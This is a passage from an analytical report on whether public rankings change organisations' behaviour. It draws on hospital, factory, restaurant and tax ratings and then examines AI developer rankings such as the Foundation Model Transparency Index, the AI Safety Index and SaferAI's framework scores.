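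Most public reports on health care have had less effect than this one. *Public reporting of provider performance*, a review of earlier report cards, finds real but small effects on efforts to improve. It suggests the effects may have been small because the report cards labeled most providers "average" and readers struggled with the statistics.

### Factories and large polluters

Indonesia's PROPER programme, launched in 1995, rated factories' pollution control by colour. Gold and green meant a factory did better than the law required, blue meant it complied, and red and black meant it fell short. The environment agency first named only the best performers. It told the other factories their ratings privately and gave them about six months to improve before it published those ratings too.

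PROPER gave factories their ratings privately before publishing them, but the factories knew that publication was coming. Any clean-up in those months could have come from learning the rating, from fear of the neighbours learning it, or from both. The improvement in Taiwanese companies' 2003 accounts is ambiguous for the same reason. PROPER's sequence can show whether a scheme with a deadline gets results, but not how much of the improvement would have happened if the ratings had stayed secret, because no group of factories was assured that they would.

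American research on polluters mostly uses ratings from KLD Research & Analytics, a firm that scored companies for investors seeking responsible businesses. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) predicted that a poor rating would prompt the strongest response, especially from companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. They studied companies that KLD rated for the first time when it expanded its coverage, and found that those with poor environmental ratings later improved more than others.

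When KLD expanded its coverage, an outsider began to measure these companies, the companies could learn its assessment, and investors could see the result, all at the same time. The study therefore supports the claim that ratings change behaviour but cannot isolate the effect of publication. The role of the grade is also uncertain, because later work on the same ratings produced conflicting results. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied companies that KLD added between 2001 and 2004 and others that it did not rate in those years. According to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, they found that companies cut their toxic emissions after being rated, whatever rating they got, and cut them more when more of their peers were also rated.

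*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports on a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that companies with favourable ratings then let their performance decline. If that holds more widely, a ranking could lead its worst performers to improve and its best to make less effort, and an average across all of them would hide both effects.

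### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For years the most celebrated evidence for publishing scores came from hygiene grades posted in restaurant windows. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for many years, so the rule mainly changed who could see the results, which made it a suitable test of publicity.

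Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose by about 5%, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%, and revenue, which had not responded to hygiene before, became about 5% higher at restaurants with an A than at those with a B. The fall in admissions was the most important evidence that kitchens had become cleaner, because higher scores alone could have meant that inspectors had become more generous once their marks could hurt a business.

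Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used more years of data to show that the fall in admissions could not support that conclusion. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Shortly before those years, one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch, while Northern California had largely escaped it. As the outbreak faded, illness fell steeply in Los Angeles but only slightly in much of the area used to estimate what would have happened without the cards.

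Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, but its salmonella rate fell by a similar amount. Between 1994 and 1999, reported cases per 100,000 people fell from 25.2 to 11.8 in Los Angeles and from 24.8 to 11.0 in Orange County. In 1998, the year Los Angeles introduced the cards, the rate fell by about 20% there and 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test by applying Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced the cards in 1998. They found an apparent effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

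There was also a mistake in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie meant to use two comparisons at once: Los Angeles against other areas, and food-borne illness against other digestive disorders, which clean kitchens should not affect. The calculation is:

effect = (food-borne change in Los Angeles − food-borne change elsewhere) − (digestive change in Los Angeles − digestive change elsewhere)

Their model let the two kinds of illness follow different paths in Los Angeles but required them to follow the same path everywhere else. Ho and colleagues show the consequences of this restriction, using the rest of Southern California as the comparison area. The figures are changes in log admissions after the cards were introduced, so -0.19 is a fall of about 17%.

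| Type of admission | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | The same area as the model fits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-borne illness | -0.19 | -0.19 | -0.05 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 | -0.05 |

With the real changes, the effect is about zero. With the model's single path, Los Angeles appears to do much better on food-borne illness and much worse on everything else. Both differences are errors, and subtracting one from the other produces an apparent effect of -0.28, a fall of about 24%.

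Part of the effect remains in some versions of the corrected model. When the comparison is with all of California and uses Jin and Leslie's original list of illnesses, the estimate for compulsory display shrinks from -0.31 to -0.20 but stays significant. It shrinks to -0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero, when Ho and colleagues add campylobacter, a common food-borne infection missing from the original list. Adding it makes the two areas' earlier trends more alike, so the comparison is fairer.

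In a reply with the same title as the re-analysis, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accept that the fall is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answer in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the effect disappears when just two more years of data from before the cards are added. Handan-Nader and Ho have the stronger case, because illness was already falling in Orange County before Los Angeles had any cards, and spillover from the cards could not explain that earlier fall.

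These results don't prove that the cards failed. Food-borne illness puts few people in hospital, and a handful of outbreaks account for most of the admissions. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier abstract that designs sound enough to avoid false positives would also miss substantial real effects. Their estimate for compulsory display, with Southern California as the comparison, is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.10, which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%.

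They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so those are unaffected. But the higher scores are now harder to interpret, because Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to answer the suspicion that inspectors had become more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure policies, reports some evidence that Los Angeles inspectors did become more lenient over time. It also reports that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego.

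There is stronger evidence that customers react to how a score is displayed. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to put the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions fell by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. The researchers then added a warning only to the pages of the worst restaurants, and intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants with a warning were also less likely to receive a second one. The warning used the same threshold for a low score as before, so it only made low scores more noticeable.

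### China's list of good taxpayers

A published grade often brings privileges, such as the awards in Taiwan's third round, and companies may respond to those instead of the publicity. A change in China's tax ratings offers a rare chance to separate the two effects. Local tax offices had long rated companies on their compliance with tax law and given the best ones benefits such as easier access to credit, but they did not publish the names. In 2014 the national tax administration introduced a single rating from A to D, and in early 2015 it began publishing the names of companies rated A, while the privileges stayed broadly similar.

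She, Yao and Zhao (2025), in *The Real Effects of Administrative Disclosure on Cross-Border Trade*, followed 98,338 exporters from 2012 to 2017. They measured each company's exports to each destination as a percentage of its sales the year before. After the first list came out, this percentage rose by 0.527 points more at companies on the list than at those left off. The difference is 7.4% of the average percentage, which was 7.09%. Before 2015, the percentages for the two groups moved together.

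However, the new national standard came at almost the same time as publication, and an A might have become more useful for getting cheap credit. She and colleagues therefore compared each exporter's sales to different countries in the same year. Cheaper credit should help a company sell everywhere, whereas a public rating should matter most where buyers know little about Chinese suppliers. Exports to countries without a free trade agreement with China did rise by an extra 0.147 points, as did exports to countries with small ethnic Chinese populations. Each difference equals about 2% of average exports, which is much smaller than the headline figure but also much harder to attribute to privileges.

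The gain was larger for small and young exporters. It was detectable only among private companies, whose accounts foreign buyers could not read, and not among listed companies, which already published audited accounts. This fits the explanation that the list helped by giving buyers new information.

The study measured buyers' behaviour, so it can't show whether publication made anyone pay their taxes more honestly. It also compares named companies with unnamed ones, so if buyers moved orders from unnamed companies to named ones, part of the 7.4% is business that the unnamed companies lost. The tax administration published only its honours list, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of naming the worst companies.

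### When publicity worked

These cases suggest six conditions for a publicity effect, some better supported than others. Hibbard and colleagues name wide circulation, an expected second report and an easily readable ranking as likely requirements. All three were present in Wisconsin at once, so the experiment could not show which of them mattered. The Chinese and San Francisco studies did compare different audiences or displays, but they measured customers' responses better than organisations' conduct.

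The table lists what someone could check for a ranking of AI developers. The last two conditions need checking separately for each indicator, because a developer might meet them for one indicator and not for another.

| Condition | Evidence | What to check for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| The grade tells its audience something new | In China, only exporters without public accounts gained | Whether customers, investors or journalists could already tell which developers disclosed little from their system cards and safety frameworks |
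| Poor performers are easy to spot | Wisconsin listed hospitals from best to worst, and warnings on Yelp strengthened customers' reactions | Whether scores differ by more than the scorers' margin of error, and whether a reader can name the lowest developers after a minute with the page |
| The result reaches people whose opinion the organisation values | Wisconsin residents remembered the low scorers, and hospitals expected their image to suffer | Whether a developer's staff, large customers and regulators have seen the ranking and can recall where the developer came |
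| The organisation expects another round | Wisconsin hospitals expected a second report within two years, although the Alliance never issued one | Whether the organisers have announced a date and criteria for the next round, and kept to them before |
| A low scorer can improve at a bearable cost | Hospitals could start work on haemorrhage within months, and Chatterji and Toffel expected cheap improvements to come first | Whether a comparable developer already discloses the item, and whether the low scorer could do so with its next model |
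| A high scorer still has a reason to improve | Companies with favourable early KLD ratings let their performance slip | Whether the leading developers have points left to earn, and whether they kept disclosing the same items after a good result |

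## What rankings of AI developers measure and how they reach a score

A developer can do well in one accurate ranking and badly in another because the two measure different things. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, marked twelve developers' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Elon Musk's company xAI got 75% for committing to tell the public about risks, and no developer scored higher. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored what developers had disclosed and put xAI joint last of 13. SaferAI had scored a promise that xAI did not always keep. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card despite a commitment to share evaluation results.

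Rankings of AI developers measure three things: what a company discloses, how well it manages risk, and how its models behave in tests. Disclosure is the easiest to check because scorers work from published documents, which anyone who doubts a score can also read. A company that loses a point can usually regain it by publishing more. However, a score based only on disclosure doesn't measure safety, since a developer could get full marks for honestly stating that it had run no safety tests.

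A score for risk management comes closer to telling the public whether a company would notice a dangerous model and stop it. But outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own description of its precautions, so a careful company that publishes little looks the same as a careless one. Scorers must also decide what counts as good risk management, and experts disagree about that more than about whether a document contains a particular number.

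A ranking based on tests of models' behaviour does not depend on what developers say about themselves. A tester can give every model the same requests and repeat the test when a new version comes out. But the results cover only the available models and the situations tested. They can't show who inside a company has the power to stop a release, or how the company uses models it has not released. A developer could also top the ranking without disclosing anything.

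The IDTRS scored disclosure. The AI ranking most like it is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which also gives one point for each yes-or-no item satisfied.

### How the FMTI counts disclosures

Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. Wan and colleagues define each indicator, explain what a company must disclose to earn the point, and give an example of a passing answer.

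The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy in 2025. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. The researchers decided that an answer as broad as "text generation" was useless, so a company must now list the capabilities it specifically worked on after the model's initial training. The SFI similarly refused points for general statements of principle.

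A company can also earn a point by admitting that it lacks the information. For example, if it does not know how much energy its cloud provider used, it can say so and name the provider. A company generally earns the point too if a contract forbids disclosure and it is clear about that obligation. Two companies can therefore earn the same point even if only one has told the public anything about the subject.

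The researchers invited 23 companies to take part. Seven agreed and had at least four weeks to write a report covering all 100 indicators. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six others they considered too significant to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI. The remaining ten, among them Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, got no score. In Taiwan, a listed company could not avoid a bad grade by declining to take part. The SFI also graded only what companies had already published, whereas a company can put new information in its FMTI report, which is published with the index.

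For the six companies that sent no report, the score depends on how well the researchers searched. They compared their search with one by an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed for 8. The researchers checked the agent's findings and combined the two sets. With only one search, some companies could have lost points for information they had published.

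Two researchers then marked every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks and settled the other 138 by discussion. That is good agreement, though two people awarding points at random at the average rate would already agree a little over half the time.

Each company, including those that had sent nothing, then saw its marks and had a week to begin its reply. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. OpenAI (35), Amazon (39), Google (41) and Anthropic (46) finished within 11 points of one another, so their order could depend on how much work each put into its reply. IBM's score of 95 is too far above theirs to be explained this way.

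The FMTI's total score is a poor guide to safety disclosure. Ten indicators concern a model's risks and the developer's measures against them, although others, such as those on incident reports and whistleblowers, also bear on safety. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 overall, about twice as much as OpenAI, but on those ten indicators OpenAI earned seven points and Writer four. A ranking of safety disclosure could use the FMTI's marks but would have to add up only those relevant to safety.

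### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement rather than a checklist like the FMTI's. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. Its stated aim, much like the Taiwanese exchange's, is to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" by making companies' practices visible.

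The July 2026 edition scores nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). "Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. "Current harms" includes models' results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), privacy, serious incidents and military use. The index therefore combines disclosure, risk management and behaviour in one score.

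The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The grading scale describes absolute standards, so every company could pass or every company could fail. Within a domain, each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The rest is simple averaging:

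domain score = average of the experts' grades in that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

Letters become numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ through 4.0 for an A and 3.7 for an A- down to 0 for an F. These are the July 2026 results:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
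|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (China) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
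| DeepSeek (China) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. The institute appears to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the table, although it is only 0.02 below the threshold for a C+. The text of the same report gives OpenAI a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C. In the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI received a C+ with a score of 2.31, so a fall of 0.03 lowered its grade in the table to a C.

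Averaging by domain also gives some indicators much more weight than others. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, but each domain counts for a sixth of the total. An indicator on existential safety therefore has, on average, two and a half times the weight of one on information sharing. That may be sensible for an index about extreme risks, but it would be strange for an index of disclosure.

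The experts choose their own weights, so they can concentrate on what matters most at each company, but they can also treat similar evidence differently. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only when grading Anthropic, although five of the other companies were also pursuing defence partnerships. Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers there.

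Five companies answered the survey, and they took the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. But their answers also give the experts evidence that nobody else could supply, and taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators of information sharing. Some of the other indicators reward a company for signing documents, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI developers or a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could support or oppose that statement and be equally open about its models, so even the information-sharing domain does not measure only disclosure.

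Disclosure also affects the grades in the other five domains. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its staff found no mention of tests for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities in the documents they consulted for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, and all three companies got an F for risk assessment. Each company could have run no such tests, or run them and published nothing about them.

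### How SaferAI marks safety frameworks

SaferAI scores developers on what they promise to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. SaferAI took the criteria from a proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A company that writes "we will" gets a higher score than one that writes "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all the scores.

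Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. To test whether the standard was unrealistic for a young industry, SaferAI combined the best mark that any developer had earned on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%. A developer with the median score could therefore triple it by adopting commitments that its competitors have already made.

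Developers' scores for the transparency of evaluation results range from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored 77% for committing to share results or summaries with the public, the government, its staff and its board. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%. OpenAI did not promise to alert anyone if a model reached its "Critical" level of capability. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to inform governments about certain dangerous models but did not commit to publishing its results. None of the twelve developers promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

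Because SaferAI reads only the frameworks, a developer gets no credit for a practice it describes only in its system cards. SaferAI also checks only whether a commitment exists, so a developer could set a danger threshold far too high and still get a good mark for defining it.

These choices explain why Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI attributes the difference to Meta's more explicit threat scenarios and monitoring commitments and to Google DeepMind's vaguer wording. But a one-point gap is very small on such a coarse scale. If all the criteria counted equally, which they do not, moving three of them from 50% to 75% would change a total by slightly more than a point.

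The two organisations' results on frameworks are not fully independent because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its safety-frameworks domain, although its own experts decide the grades. The two also assessed different versions of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI marked the May 2025 version, and the institute's experts graded a later one with a weaker commitment to pause development.

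### Leaderboards of model behaviour

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a ranking of models by how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis scores both because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. It gives refusals more weight because the harmful requests concern things that almost everyone condemns. For now it leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer.

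FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has a 2026 leaderboard. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes another project, which compares models acting as autonomous agents. In that comparison, models differed widely in safety, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services but runs open-weight models itself, without separate safety filters. This realistically shows what a determined user could obtain, but a closed model's better score may come partly from the service around it.

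A developer whose models behave well in tests can still disclose poorly. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected, but the company still got an F for risk assessment. Behaviour tests could also support a disclosure ranking by checking developers' claims, which the SFI did not do for the companies it ranked. For example, if a developer reports in a system card that its model refuses nearly all dangerous requests, an outside tester can check whether that is plausible.

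### Reranking the nine companies

The table uses the July 2026 grades to test how much the order of companies depends on what a ranking counts. It compares a ranking by the average of each company's six letter grades with a ranking by information sharing alone. Anthropic's letters, for example, convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. Its published score is 2.66 because the institute averaged the exact domain scores, which are more precise than the letters. An equals sign marks a tie.

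| Company | Information sharing | Rank | Average of six letters | Rank | Published score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.3 | 1 | 2.55 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.7 | 2= | 2.10 | 2 | 2.28 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.7 | 2= | 1.95 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.3 | 4 | 1.05 | 4 | 1.32 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 1.0 | 5= | 0.57 | 6 | 0.88 | 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.0 | 5= | 0.68 | 5 | 0.87 | 6 |
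| xAI | 1.0 | 5= | 0.45 | 7 | 0.65 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 8= | 0.23 | 8 | 0.47 | 8 |
| Mistral | 0.7 | 8= | 0.12 | 9 | 0.33 | 9 |

Ranking the companies on information sharing alone creates some ties but doesn't reverse the order of any two companies. Companies that are open about their work may also manage risk better. Disclosure may also raise a company's grades in every category, because experts can give credit only for what they can see. An expert's general impression of a company could also influence every grade. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

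The institute gives the six domains equal weight, so averaging the letter grades reproduces its order, except that Alibaba moves ahead of Z.ai. Alibaba's letters match Z.ai's in five domains and are better in governance, yet its published score is 0.01 lower. Rounding can explain this, because an F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai has three Fs and Alibaba has two, so Z.ai's letters could understate its underlying scores by more.

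A difference of 0.01 is too small to support a ranking. If five experts graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba's grade by a typical step of 0.3, its overall score would rise by 0.3 ÷ (5 × 6), or 0.01, which would close the gap. Thin margins are not unusual in this index. In the December 2025 edition, the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of one another.

The order at the top is much more secure. Anthropic's letter grades are at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and the same is true of OpenAI compared with Google DeepMind and of Google DeepMind compared with Meta. No set of weights applied to these grades could therefore reverse the order of those four.

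The lower ranks depend on which subjects are scored. On current harms alone, Z.ai and Alibaba (1.7) would overtake Meta (0.7), DeepSeek would tie with Meta, and xAI would join Mistral in last place with 0. Meta's fourth place overall therefore depends on the institute's decision to count current harms as only a sixth of the total.

### Who could check the scores

Changing the weights tests only one part of a ranking. How easily an outsider can check the grades themselves varies widely between rankings. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) makes the FMTI's 13 company reports public, so another team could mark the same reports against the same notes. SaferAI publishes its weights, along with the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 marks. In both cases, a company that objects can dispute a particular mark.

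The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and the companies' survey answers, so another panel could grade them. But outsiders cannot repeat the original calculation, because the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential. Confidentiality may make it easier for an academic to give a low grade to a company that funds research or hires students. It also hides disagreement, because a C that every expert gave looks the same as a C that averages Bs and Ds. The institute could publish the range of grades without naming anyone.

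A checklist also involves judgement. The FMTI's researchers used theirs to choose the indicators, 55 of which were completely new in 2025. But readers can see these choices, which apply equally to every company. That is a strong reason to prefer a checklist for ranking disclosure. Grading risk management requires more judgement, because a checklist can establish that a company has a safety committee but not whether its executives listen to it.

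### Scorers with a stake in the result

The Future of Life Institute campaigns as well as grading developers. In the same report, it calls on companies to keep their promises to pause development, whatever their competitors do. It says it chose its experts for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest, and they work as volunteers. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, an organisation that advocates AI regulation. Companies' engagement with safety regulation is one of the indicators. An expert with no financial tie to any developer can still want the public to think that developers are doing badly.

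Such a preference would probably affect the level of the grades more than the order, because low grades for every company strengthen the case for regulation regardless of which company ranks first. The order could also be biased if experts marked down companies for opposing laws that the experts support. If the experts have this bias, the finding that Anthropic scored higher than Meta is probably more reliable than the finding that no company deserved a B.

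SaferAI helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its safety framework and then ranked the company third of twelve, with a score of 24%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* discloses this help in a footnote. A framework written with SaferAI's advice is likely to meet SaferAI's criteria, even without favouritism. G42's rank is therefore weak evidence that it manages risk better than the nine developers below it.

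Two leading members of the FMTI team had outside ties. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that the scores were final by then and that Rishi Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions. Bommasani had helped write the European Union's code of practice, and companies that signed it scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that did not. Neither tie shows that the scores are wrong, and because the scores are public, a rival company could challenge any that looked generous.

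Artificial Analysis developed its list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft and with support from other companies, several of which build models themselves. These partners also identified the harms of most concern, which the ranking covers first. They know a great deal about how customers use models, but they could also steer a ranking towards problems that their own products handle well. Starting with harms that almost everyone condemns limits their scope to do so.

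In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asks developers about their financial, governance and commercial ties to outside evaluators. The organisers of any ranking could answer the same questions about themselves and publish the answers next to the scores.

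## What AI developers disclosed after they were ranked

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) gave AI developers an average score of 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. The researchers changed how they collected information in 2024, and in 2025 they changed most of the indicators and many of the companies, so these averages alone do not show whether the ranking led developers to disclose more. The table therefore follows the nine companies that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025.

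| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | -9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | -5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | -6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | -2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | -14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | -29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | -37 |

Six of these companies were also in the 2023 edition. Their average score rose from 36 to 54, then fell to 43, losing about three-fifths of the gain.

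### The rise in 2024

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for earning a point, but this time the researchers asked 19 developers to report on every indicator, and 14 agreed. A company could include facts it had never published, and the researchers spent several weeks going over the answers with each company before releasing the final reports.

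All 14 companies disclosed new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some answers weren't detailed enough to earn a point, so the new information added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44, which is 7 points above the 2023 average. Companies gained at most roughly 7 points by publishing more on their own after the first ranking, and probably less, because the researchers may have missed some public information in 2023 and scored several different models and companies in 2024.

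Companies most often disclosed new information about the people who prepare training data, the computing power used in training, and the rules for using the models. The largest share was about labour, mainly because several companies clarified that they used no outside data workers. They earned points much as a Taiwanese company did by writing "0" for its auditor's other fees. The disclosures about computing power had more substance. Six companies revealed for the first time how much they had used, four how long training had taken, and four how much energy it had consumed. Writer, for example, reported 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and 207 tonnes of carbon emissions. AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model the researchers were scoring.

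OpenAI disclosed one new fact, that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, and the company's score rose by one point.

Companies also disclosed more about risks, but they tended to disclose what was easy. In 2024, 12 of the 14 companies described their models' risks, but only five had published an adequate evaluation of unintentional harm, and only four had published one of deliberate misuse. The rise from 37 to 58 therefore overstates the improvement for someone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

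### Whether companies responded to the score or to the question

The researchers had published scores for the eight companies that returned from 2023 before asking them for a report. The six newcomers received only the request. If a company's own published score made it disclose more, the returning companies should have scored higher than the newcomers, but they averaged about 58 and the newcomers averaged 57.5.

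The two groups were not perfectly matched. Three of the six newcomers had released their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, compared with three of the eight returning companies, and developers that released weights tended to score higher. The newcomers could also read the 2023 results and knew that the researchers would publish their scores this time. The comparison therefore can't show that publicity had no effect, but it does suggest that already having a public score added little to the effect of being asked.

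Bommasani and colleagues took the idea for this comparison from research on face recognition. An audit had found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some groups of people than for others. A year later, a second audit found that all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as the other three had started with. If companies respond to being named, those named should improve more than those that were not, and the FMTI scores do not show this pattern.

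The companies with the lowest scores in 2023 made some of the largest gains. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and Amazon 29, compared with 6 for Meta, which had ranked first. This resembles Chatterji and Toffel's finding that companies with poor environmental ratings improved most. But low scorers also had the most points they could easily gain. A team including Hugging Face gained 32 points with a different model, although Hugging Face had been near the top in 2023.

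Companies' comments to the researchers also suggest that the request for information mattered. A common obstacle to disclosure was the need for approval from lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives. A deadline and a list of 100 questions give somebody inside a large company a reason to seek those approvals. Some developers said they took part because their customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. This is a form of market pressure, but it came from customers' own questions and not necessarily from the published ranking.

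### The fall in 2025

The average fell by 17 points between the second and third editions, and roughly two-thirds of that fall came from changes in which companies were in the index. The five companies that left, including the top scorer of 2024, had averaged about 63. The four that joined, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2.

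The indicators also changed: only nine stayed the same, and many of the others became harder to satisfy. Measuring how many points companies lost as a result would require scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators. IBM and Writer still improved their scores. Wan and colleagues supplied sample answers for the first time in 2025, and IBM followed their format almost throughout. Part of its gain may be skill at filling in the form, as with Taiwanese companies that could copy the SFI's sample answers. But IBM also disclosed facts that no other company did, such as the sources of the data it had licensed.

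Companies also put in less effort, with the number submitting reports falling from 14 to seven. The reports companies prepared averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those the researchers had to prepare for them. Companies that decline to write a report are probably more secretive to begin with, so Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on material companies have to publish anyway, such as terms of use. Companies without their own reports scored about three-quarters as much as the others on those six indicators, but less than half as much on the whole index. This difference suggests that companies disclose more because they write a report.

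Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral had also switched from a flagship model with open weights to one with closed weights, so its 37-point fall reflects a change in its business as well as in its openness. Neither explanation applies to Meta, whose score fell by 29 points, or OpenAI, whose score fell by 14, and both companies submitted reports in both years.

The remaining cause is true withdrawal, in which a company stops disclosing something it used to disclose. Wan and colleagues found several cases:

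- AI21 Labs had reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions for its 2024 model, including an energy figure of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. For its 2025 model it gave none of these and referred readers to its computing providers' sustainability programmes. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power and no longer did so. Its system card for GPT-4 had explained how reviewers and automated systems enforced its usage policies, and its card for the o3 model said much less.
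- Meta had said that it trained its 2024 model on 16,000 chips of a particular type. In 2025 it gave the type but not the number. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, and no equivalent of the list of prohibited behaviours it had given for Llama 2.

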